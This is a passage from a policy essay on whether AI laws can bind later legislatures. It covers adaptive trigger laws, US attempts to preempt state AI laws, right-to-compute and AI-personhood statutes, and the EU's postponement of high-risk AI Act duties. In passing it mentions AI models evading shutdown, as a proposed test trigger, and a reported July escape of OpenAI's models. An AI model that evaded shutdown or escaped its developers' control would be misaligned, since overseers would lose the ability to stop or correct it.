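All these measures restrict AI first and set terms for relaxing the restriction. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, instead proposes that legislatures pass laws now that would take effect only when AI has a stated impact or reaches a stated level of ability. For example, mounting job losses would trigger extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage, while job growth would trigger better sick leave and cuts to corporate subsidies.

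Some of his rules would tighten gradually. For example, lawmakers could ban more and more training data about human psychological weaknesses as models grew more capable, to keep the models from becoming too good at manipulation. Other rules would apply all at once, and he suggests that lawmakers consider an absolute ban, after some point, on linking biological design models to robots that can make what the models design.

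He expects that legislators would act before a problem became hard to stop, that they would have to think through several futures, and that companies would know in advance which rules were coming. He does not want to bind anyone, and notes that legislators "could always change the adaptive regulations". He also cites the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar, who thinks laws of this kind avoid improperly entrenching the current majority.

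A trigger does let legislators who disagree about the future support the same law without first settling that disagreement. In the worked model, a benefits law costs 6 and is worth 10 if AI destroys many jobs, but only 2 if it does not. A pessimist who puts the chance of mass job losses at 60 percent values the law at 0.8 after costs. An optimist who puts it at 10 percent values the law at −3.2 and votes no. If the law takes effect only when the losses occur, it is worth 2.4 after costs to the pessimist and 0.4 to the optimist, so both can support it.

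A third legislator believes that, even after mass job losses, the benefits would be worth only 4. She expects a net loss of 2 whenever the law takes effect, so she opposes it whatever the odds. She disagrees with the other two about what a society owes people who lose their work. This is the sort of disagreement Waldron had in mind, and no trigger can remove it.

The other two would soon disagree as well. Someone who likes the benefits will want them to start at 6 percent unemployment, while someone who fears the cost will insist on 12. They must also decide what to count. The unemployment rate is easy to check, but a banking crisis could raise it even if AI had no effect. A count of jobs lost to AI would fit the purpose better, but officials would have to judge the cause of each loss, and both employers and unions would try to influence them. Triggers based on a model's test scores are also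 open to manipulation, because a developer may be able to keep a score just below the threshold.

A trigger also changes who needs the votes: the benefits start automatically and their opponents must find 60 senators to stop them, whereas without a trigger supporters would have to find 60 after the jobs had gone. Legislators adopt the trigger while the cost is still remote, which is when the half-weight legislature of the worked model was willing to pass its rule. This appeals to a majority that expects its successors to give in to pressure. But successors who have honestly changed their minds face the same obstacle as they would with any old statute, except that it appears on a date nobody chose.

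Skladany's method would suit the safety part of S. 4214 better than the rest. Congress could require construction to stop if independent tests show that leading models can evade shutdown, and let it resume when new models pass. The 2031 majority that wanted strict licensing without union rules could accept that. It would still have to trust whoever ran the tests, and a majority that doubted the tests measured anything important would object to them as strongly as to the moratorium.

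## Laws that would stop later legislatures from regulating AI

The Sanders moratorium would stop companies from building until Congress had regulated AI. Since 2025, other members of Congress have tried to stop the states from regulating AI, and some state legislators have proposed limits on their own legislature's power to regulate it. Anyone who finds the Ulysses comparison persuasive for safety rules has to consider it for these measures too, because in the worked model a legislature tempted to pass bad laws had as much reason to bind itself as one tempted to repeal good ones.

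### From a ten-year ban to a three-year one

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into their budget bill. The ban covered laws aimed specifically at AI, but not laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would have replaced the AI-specific laws with "essentially nothing".

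In a debate reported in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the ban by arguing that state legislators who have written a law "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and then obstruct national rules. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, replied that people expected Congress to rein in technology companies, not to give them "blanket immunity".

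The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, as Representative Ted Lieu recalled in Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*. Republicans who favor states' rights had joined social conservatives and Democrats in opposing it, according to a Punchbowl News story reproduced by the Tech Oversight Project (2025). Despite that margin, by November House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was looking for a way to attach similar language to the annual defense bill, and *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described Republicans circulating the text again. A letter from the Office of Congresswoman Matsui (2025) urged congressional leaders to keep the language out of the bill, and Lieu later said that it "was not going to get in".

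President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. The order is not a statute, and Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

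Pressure can still change state laws without that authority. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a lighter law before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been the reason, since Colorado had amended the act before. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC responded that the commission also lacks that power.

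The next attempt in Congress was the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released in draft on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, it would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire federally licensed auditors. Bullock reports that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, moved Trahan to support the bill.

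According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback and introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The new majority takes over in January, but Trump keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*), so neither party can settle the question alone.

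| Attempt | Effect on the states | Duration | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | No laws aimed specifically at AI | Ten years | Senate rejected it, 99–1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | The same | Ten years | Left out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | Until a president revokes it | No court ruling against a state law |
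| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No laws on the development of models | Three years | Sponsors narrowed it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on developers in three areas | None stated in the official summary | Under revision |

### The case for one rule and the case for fifty

The best argument for preemption is that a state's AI rules reach people who have no vote there. Obernolte and Trahan wrote, in an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines." State rules also cross those lines, because a developer is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas. In practice, a California law about training governs Texans too. On this view, the states bind other people, and Congress is protecting a national majority from them.

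Bullock also makes an argument about competence. Illinois now requires large developers to undergo audits, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed standards. He expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of those who approve companies without proper scrutiny. He also warns about the alternative to legislation, citing the administration's use of export controls in June, which forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from the public and gave the company no process to contest the decision.

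Both arguments support a national law, but they do little to support the 2025 ban, which had no national law attached. If Congress only forbids the states to act and adopts no safety rules of its own, developers are free by default, even though no majority of the country's representatives has decided what the rules should be. Lieu accepted that a patchwork of state laws was "not ideal" but thought the states were justified in stepping in while there was no national framework.

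Opponents of the June draft still thought the exchange was a bad one. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state lawmakers feared losing the power to deal with AI's worst effects.

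People also disagreed about how much the draft would override. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) lists a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. It describes the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", though Roll Call pointed out that the bill doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Bullock's much longer list includes a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many state laws on chatbots and children.

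Whether a state AI law survives a federal preemption clause depends on how courts read the clause. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court considered a federal law that barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had not handled as the state required. The Court held that the federal law overrode the sales ban because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. Bullock expects judges to treat state AI laws the same way. A state could still limit the hours a child spends with a chatbot, because a company can comply without changing the model. Courts would probably strike down a rule that a company could satisfy only by retraining the model, even if its drafters called it a rule about deployment.

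Bullock thinks the draft's federal framework is the best anyone has proposed, but that the bill as written would be harmful. His main worry is that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI will be more capable and its risks harder to deny. This worry is reasonable because states have so far passed AI safety laws much more easily than Congress has.

Obernolte is surely right that legislators feel creative ownership of the laws they write and defend them, and Dickinson and Frazier made a similar point about how hard statutes are to undo. But companies that had spent ten years without state rules would defend that arrangement just as hard. Congress also learns from the states. Bullock notes that Obernolte and Trahan's draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, which California enacted a few months after the Senate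 rejected the ten-year ban. If the ban had passed, they would have had no working state law to copy.

### Congress keeps all its own options

None of these federal measures is self-binding, even in form, because they limit the options not of Congress but of state legislatures, such as those of California, New York and Illinois.

Congress and a state legislature have different electorates, so a federal ban on state AI laws can bind a state majority that opposes it. A defender might still argue that Americans, who elect both, are restraining themselves from acting hastily at the local level. But suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of Californians and 45 percent of other Americans want a strict law. California has about 12 percent of the population, so nationally 48 percent want the law and 52 percent do not. A federal ban stops the 70 percent in California from having the law, while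 the 52 percent give up nothing because they never wanted it.

Preemption can still be legitimate, since the Constitution makes federal law supreme and Congress overrides state laws on many subjects. But its supporters have to defend it as one government overruling another, not as a government binding itself.

Like any statute, a ban would also have restrained later Congresses, in this case considerably. Republicans tried to pass the 2025 ban through the budget process, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate. On the morning after the 2026 election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. Had the ban been law, they would have been four senators short of the 60 needed to end debate on an ordinary repeal bill. To override a veto, they would have needed 11 more senators and at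 least 29 more House members. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban suggests that some Republicans would have helped, but Democrats would still have needed their votes to restore the states' power to regulate AI, despite holding large majorities in both chambers.

### What an expiry date changes

If a ban on state laws is permanent, its opponents must pass a repeal to end it. A sunset clause instead requires the ban's supporters to pass a renewal to keep it. Since ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, a ban with 41 to 59 supporters there would survive if it were permanent but lapse if it had a sunset clause. Trahan's office said the three-year limit was meant to force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue".

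Shortening the period from ten years to three also reduces the number of elections held before it ends. A ten-year ban that began in July 2025 would have spanned five House elections, two presidential elections, and at least one election for every Senate seat. A three-year ban that began in the summer of 2026 would have spanned two House elections and one presidential election. The majority in office when it expired might still include many of the people who adopted it, so it would impose less on anyone else.

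Three years is still a long time given how fast AI changes. A state that wanted to respond to the July escape of OpenAI's models with a new rule on how developers test their models would have had to wait until 2029.

The draft's federal duties on transparency and audits would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper. If Congress could not agree on a renewal, developers would have lost these duties on the day the states regained their powers. The Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes preemption, which replaces state laws with federal ones, from a moratorium, which only pauses state authority. The draft combined the two, so California, New York and Illinois could presumably have enforced their safety laws again after the pause. Developers who dislike having several regulators would then have had a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for renewal. Supporters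 of strict rules would therefore have been in a better bargaining position than under a permanent ban.

Laws with sunset clauses can be hard to renew, but they can also be renewed out of habit. Madison warned Jefferson that a society could lose laws it needed because renewal is difficult. The draft would have extended one example, a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Roll Call reports that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped hold up a long-term renewal. By contrast, Congress habitually renewed parts of the PATRIOT Act, the 2001 surveillance law, for years. Bullock fears that a three-year framework could also keep being renewed and lock in the rules of 2026 "indefinitely".

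The FRONTIER Act, the July successor to the June draft, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. The summary mentions no expiry for the bill's limit on the states. That limit is much narrower than the draft's, since it covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, but it could last much longer.

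The summary also describes a power for officials to raise the computing power and spending thresholds that bring a developer under the law, but not one to lower them. If a model below the thresholds turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to change them itself, while the states might be barred from filling the gap. The sponsors want to spare small companies, but the bill makes it easier to narrow coverage than to widen it.

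Trahan's floor preemption would remove most of this difficulty. According to the Center for American Progress, the Clean Air Act works in roughly this way, setting a federal baseline and letting states go further. But supporters of uniform rules would lose much of what they wanted. Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for avoiding "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and a floor would permit one. Somebody would also have to decide which laws count as more protective. If a state required more frequent audits but let the developer choose its auditor, reasonable judges could rank that law above or below the federal one.

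### A right to compute

Right-to-compute measures come closer to self-binding, because a state legislature adopts them to limit its own future laws. They treat owning and using computers as a right that government may restrict only if it meets a compelling-interest test. The government must show that the restriction is necessary to serve an interest of the highest importance and goes no further than it has to.

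Courts normally require a state to show only that a business regulation, such as a licensing requirement for large AI training runs, is reasonably connected to a legitimate aim. Under the compelling-interest test, the state would have to prove that the danger was serious, that licensing would reduce it, and that a milder measure, such as a duty to report, would not be enough.

New Hampshire considered putting such a right into its constitution, but the proposed amendment, CACR 6, failed in January 2026 after a committee voted 17 to 0 against it. If it had passed, it would have bound later majorities tightly, because amending the state's constitution takes three fifths of each chamber and then two thirds of those voting on the question. Supporters of AI regulation would have needed 240 of the 400 representatives and 15 of the 24 senators just to put a repeal to the voters. A statutory version,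 HB 1124, went to interim study, which in the second year of a session usually ends a bill unless someone files it again.

Supporters could point to a lapse they want to prevent, such as a frightened legislature banning useful technology after a single accident. Their rule would also be more flexible than a flat ban on regulation, since the test allows regulation once the evidence is strong enough. In the terms of the worked model, it is a rule with a court as its verifier.

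Suppose experts put the chance that a new kind of model causes a disaster at 10 percent. A state that had to prove a ban was necessary might well fail, so development would go ahead. The *Statement on Superintelligence* reverses that burden, and the same 10 percent estimate would keep its ban in place because scientists had not agreed that the technology was safe. Each approach therefore favors one outcome while the evidence is unclear. A later majority might want to change who bears the burden, and a constitutional amendment would take that choice away from it.

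Montana adopted a right to compute in 2025 as an ordinary statute, which the next legislature can repeal or override. The act therefore restrains cities, counties and state agencies much more than it restrains the legislature, though it may influence judges when a later law is unclear. In practice, the legislature has limited other bodies while keeping its own freedom, as in federal preemption but on a smaller scale.

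### Laws that deny AI personhood

At least nine state legislatures have considered or passed a different kind of law, which declares that AI systems cannot be legal persons, or that they have no consciousness or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House approved another in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review in June 2026, Tony Rost, who directs an organization called The Harder Problem, objects that none of these measures contains a sunset clause or provides for scientific review, and that every one "closes the question of AI personhood permanently".

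These laws are ordinary statutes, so they don't legally bind later legislatures. Each legislature can repeal its own by the same majority it needed to pass it. If Oklahoma's bill became law, 51 of the 101 House members could vote to repeal it, with the Senate's agreement and the governor's signature. A sunset clause would require legislators to revisit the law, which they already have the power to do.

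Rost makes a stronger point about the effects of such laws while they are in force. He compares them with the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using certain funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years. Officials and researchers avoided more than the law prohibited. If agencies similarly treat the question of AI's inner states as settled, they may stop asking it.

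The Dickey Amendment is an awkward example for his remedy, though, because it effectively had a one-year sunset. It was part of a spending law, and Congress had to put it into each new one to keep it in force. Congress kept renewing it. An expiry date forces legislators to vote on a provision again, but it can't ensure that they reconsider it.

Rost's other suggestion might do more. A body such as the National Academies, which advise the government on science, would publish an assessment whenever the understanding of AI cognition had materially changed, and the legislature would then have to review the law. Scientists would judge only whether the evidence had changed, leaving the decision to elected members. This also suits a question on which experts are unsure. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of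 inner experience within a decade. He accepts that these estimates do not warrant precautionary rules now, and that it is sensible for legislators to try to stop companies from shifting blame onto their software.

The case for a sunset is stronger for Utah's law than for a safety rule such as an audit requirement, where a lapse through neglect would end the audits. A similar lapse in Utah's law would do little damage. Judges could consider whether an AI system is a person if someone raised the question, but no system would become one automatically.

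These laws also restrict other bodies more than the legislature that passes them. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave a river legal rights in 2024, a state representative introduced a bill to forbid legal status for a list of nonhuman things, including AI. Such a bill would bar cities and courts from recognizing that status. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law on similar grounds, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

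### Whether the parties want the same thing

Any of these measures would constrain a later majority more if the parties disagree more about AI. If both parties want roughly the same AI rules, a change of power threatens those rules less, and making them hard to change would override fewer people's wishes.

There is broad agreement on who should regulate AI. In June 2026, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to drop preemption from the Great American AI Act. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. The White House's preemption proposal in March had already put it in conflict with Republican and Democratic states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

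But if Obernolte's remark is right, we would expect legislators to object to losing power even if they disagree about how to use it. Texas has forbidden AI systems built for particular harmful purposes, Colorado first tried to prevent discrimination by algorithms, and Utah has denied AI systems personhood. A Texas Republican and a Colorado Democrat could both sign the letter to Congress while opposing each other's state bills.

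Evidence from voters is harder to interpret. Hashim reports that more than 30 local and state ballot measures to restrict data centers passed in November 2026, which suggests that suspicion of the industry extends beyond one party's strongholds. But a vote against a data center may have more to do with electricity prices than with dangerous models, and Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes for Congress. The majority that takes office in January will differ on preemption from the one it replaces, though few voters chose it for that reason.

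## The European Union's postponed duties for high-risk AI

A legislature can also commit its successors by passing a law now that takes effect later. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, companies would have to meet its most demanding duties from August 2026 and August 2027 unless legislators changed the law first. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect six days before the first group of duties would have started.

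These duties apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, assessing credit or helping the police. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. Companies that supply either kind must check the quality of their data, document how the system works, make human oversight possible, and make sure the system is accurate and secure.

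| Duty | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system, and labeling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
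| High-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Two more banned practices | None | 2 December 2026 |

### From a conditional date to a fixed one

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are turning them into technical standards. Companies don't have to use the standards, but once the EU has formally recognized one, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. Without a standard, each company has to work out what a requirement such as accuracy means for its product, and the authorities may disagree.

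The European Commission, which proposes and administers EU law, asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, which would have left companies more than a year to prepare. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers vote, the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the first high-risk duties would begin. By the time of that change, the standards were likely to arrive only in the second half of 2026. In October 2025 the standards organizations adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" that let them skip the final vote on a draft that had done well in consultation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

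In November the European Commission proposed to make the start of the duties depend on the standards. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission would issue a decision once companies had enough support from standards, guidelines or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission writes itself. The duties would begin six months after that decision for high-risk uses and twelve months after it for high-risk products. If the Commission never issued the decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

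Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and turned these latest possible dates into fixed ones. Members of Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for these two dates. But an association of small businesses preferred to link the duties to the standards, and two telecommunications groups wanted them to start only a full year after the standards were in place.

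Fixed dates help companies plan, but under the Commission's version the duties could have started earlier than those dates but not later. If the Commission had issued its decision on 1 January 2027, for example, the rules for hiring software would have applied from July of that year, giving job applicants five more months of protection.

### Three institutions and a deadline

The EU delayed the duties through its ordinary legislative procedure, which it had also used to pass the Act. Only the Commission can propose a change. Parliament can then approve it by a majority of the votes cast, while the Council needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four governments can block a change if their countries hold more than 35 percent of the population. Germany, France, Italy and any other member would meet that threshold.

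The Act therefore has no special protection against amendment, but it is harder to change than an ordinary statute is in most national parliaments. A party that won every seat in the European Parliament on a promise to repeal it could not introduce the bill. The start date added some protection, because the duties would have taken effect by default in August 2026 if any of the three institutions had refused to delay them or if negotiations had taken too long.

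Parliament and the Council both agreed to postpone the duties. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The process took a little over seven months from the Commission's proposal to the Council's final vote. Rules that require several institutions to agree stop any one of them from changing a law alone, but they don't protect the law when all of them want the same change.

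### What stayed and what became stricter

The same regulation made parts of the Act stricter. It bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the bans if it builds a system to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and repeatable and the supplier has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, and the law firm Cooley notes that they make no exception for systems already on the market. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, connects the ban on "nudification" with a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot.

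The Commission's AI Office also gained powers much like those of a competition regulator. It can inspect companies, accept binding commitments from them, and fine them up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's proposals for looser rules. A company that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk class must still register it, though with less paperwork, and may use sensitive personal data to look for bias only where strictly necessary.

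Other changes loosened the Act permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but only to take measures to support that knowledge. The regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, so that fewer products count as high-risk. It also moves AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the separate law on machines, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.

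### How much the late standards explain

The official reason for the delay is new information about readiness. According to the regulation's preamble, the standards and the national authorities were both late, and starting on time would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the date. The choice of which duties to postpone mostly fits this account. The rules for general-purpose models and for labeling deepfakes did not depend on the missing standards, and they stayed on schedule, except for four extra months to mark the output of older systems.

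The standards were late. The first, on how companies manage quality, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. It took legal effect only on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, ten weeks after the duties were originally due to start. A post by Adam Leon Smith gives ordinary reasons for the delay, including the number of standards, the novelty of some requirements, and the need for agreement in an unusually large committee.

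But the institutions that cited the lack of preparation had caused some of it. Member states should have named their supervising authorities by August 2025. Several missed that date, and governments then voted in the Council for a delay that the regulation justifies partly by the missing authorities. The Act also allowed the Commission to write common specifications if the standards did not arrive, but the preamble lists these specifications as late too. This is close to the flood-plain problem that Kydland and Prescott described. A government that expects a postponement has little reason to hurry, and its slowness then becomes a good argument for postponing.

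The delay also covers duties that need no technical standard. An employer that uses a high-risk system must tell workers about it beforehand and assign a competent person to oversee it. Employers could have done both in August 2026, although some countries would have had no authority to check.

### Pressure from industry and abroad

Critics saw the delay as a surrender. Before the Commission published its proposal, civil society organizations and trade unions called for an immediate halt to any attempt to reopen the Act. The consumer organization BEUC objected to the delay and said the package went far beyond "targeted modification". Corporate Europe Observatory, which studies lobbying, called the Commission's plans "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". In Parliament, the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

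There is evidence of pressure. Niestadt reports that several business representatives asked for a new timetable in the Commission's consultation, while campaigners and citizens opposed one. In August 2025 President Trump had threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The official case for the package was also openly economic. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU announced its final vote and presented the law as a step toward "a more competitive European Union". It traced the package to a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank.

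None of this proves a lapse. Companies were right that the standards were missing, and a legislature may in good faith give more weight to growth. The same law also banned products and gave a regulator new powers to fine companies, which legislators under pressure don't usually do, though public anger over nudification made the ban easy to support.

The Commission's handling of the evidence is more suspicious. It did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, the changes were "technical in nature" and there were no options worth comparing. Parliament and the Council then chose a different option for the dates, which shows that an alternative existed. The Commission did estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, or between 15 and 45 cents for each person in the EU. Without an estimate of the harm that the duties would have prevented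 in the meantime, nobody can say whether these savings justified the delay. A legislature that gives too much weight to the present would examine the savings closely and the harm only vaguely.

Some critics of the Act were disappointed too. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. If the duties are too heavy, they will be just as heavy in 2027. Strotz's "mañana effect" would lead us to expect lawmakers to postpone a rule without deciding whether it is right.

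### The elections of 2024

Turnover is the weakest of the three explanations, at least for the vote itself. The outgoing Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, less than three months before elections that strengthened the parties of the right. But the delay did not depend on those parties' votes. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the following breakdown by political group.

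| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (center-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
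| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The Conservatives and the two far-right groups cast 33 of the 423 votes in favor, and most of their 174 members who took part abstained. If all 174 had voted no, the delay would still have passed by 390 to 225. All three groups complained that the package did not simplify enough. The Patriots tried to have the deal rejected outright and lost by 468 votes to 135.

The Commission also had the same president, Ursula von der Leyen, when it proposed the Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay. But her priorities had shifted, as had those of the national leaders who called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024. The change is more like that of Waldron's Bridget, who changes her own mind, than like the arrival of a new majority with new aims.

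The election may still have mattered indirectly. After 2024 the center-right could pass some laws with the parties to its right, so Socialists and Greens had a reason to accept a modest delay rather than risk a larger one. That would help explain why 35 Greens voted for a package that their group had described as giving in to blackmail. They also welcomed the package's ban on nudification, and may have voted for it for that reason alone.

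### What a second delay would show

The worked model shows why we can't tell from the 2026 vote whether the legislators were tempted or had learned something. Suppose the rule costs 12 in its first year without standards and 6 with them, and its later benefit is 10 either way. An unbiased legislature values starting now at −12 + 10 = −2 and starting a year later, with standards, at −6 + 10 = 4. It will postpone unless the extra year does more than 6 in harm. The half-weight legislature values starting now at −12 + 5 = −7 and starting a year later at half of 4, or 2, so it postpones too.

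The two legislatures start to act differently once the standards exist. The unbiased one values the rule at 4 and lets it take effect, but the tempted one values it at −6 + 5 = −1 and looks for another reason to wait.

December 2027 will therefore be a better test than August 2026 was. If the main standards are ready in time and the Commission still proposes a delay, it will not be able to blame late standards. If the standards are late again, a second delay would be harder to interpret, and it would matter whether the Commission had written common specifications and governments had appointed their authorities. A proposal to remove the duties would suggest a change of aims. Such a proposal could come from the broader review of EU digital law that the Commission has begun.

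Turnover will also be easier to rule out as an explanation if the duties are postponed again. The Parliament of 2024 set dates that fell halfway through its successor's term, so its members did not have to face the companies when compliance came due. Both new dates fall before the next European elections, in 2029. Most of the members who chose December 2027 will still be in office when it arrives, as will the Commission, although national elections may change some of the governments in the Council. The postponed dates are therefore closer to self-binding than the original ones were.

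### What a starting date commits a legislature to

Like Skladany's triggers, a future starting date makes a law easier to pass and means its opponents must find the votes to stop it. Dickinson and Frazier recommended delayed starts for a different reason, to give an agency time to become competent. The European case shows that this is risky, because if a law cannot sensibly begin until certain bodies are ready, those bodies can postpone it by being slow.

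A law whose duties do not yet apply also has few defenders. In Dickinson and Frazier's account, most of what makes statutes "sticky" happens only after the duties apply. Before then, no job applicant has won a case under the law, and a company that prepared early has spent money that its slower competitors saved. After one delay, a sensible company will prepare more slowly for the next date, which makes another delay more likely.

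The postponement will have effects beyond 2027 because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the start date has to meet the duties only if its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to private employers for years. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whatever their age. This exemption was in the Act from the beginning, but moving the start date extended it to another 16 months' worth of hiring and credit software. The effect may be modest for programs that suppliers redesign often and larger for those that employers install and leave alone.

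Legislators could have postponed the duties and kept August 2026 as the cutoff for the exemption. Products launched during the delay would then have had to comply from December 2027, which would have given their designers a reason to prepare. Companies could object to designing for standards they had not seen, but they would have had until the new date to correct their products.

The Commission's conditional start also usefully tied the duties to readiness while capping the wait. Its weakness was that the Commission, which was partly responsible for supplying the support, would also have judged whether enough of it was ready. An independent body could make that judgment. The law could also start a reduced set of duties on a fixed date even if every standard is late, beginning with duties that need no standard, such as telling workers that an AI system is helping to assess them.

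## How two older commitments fared: Germany's debt brake and Britain's Climate Change Act

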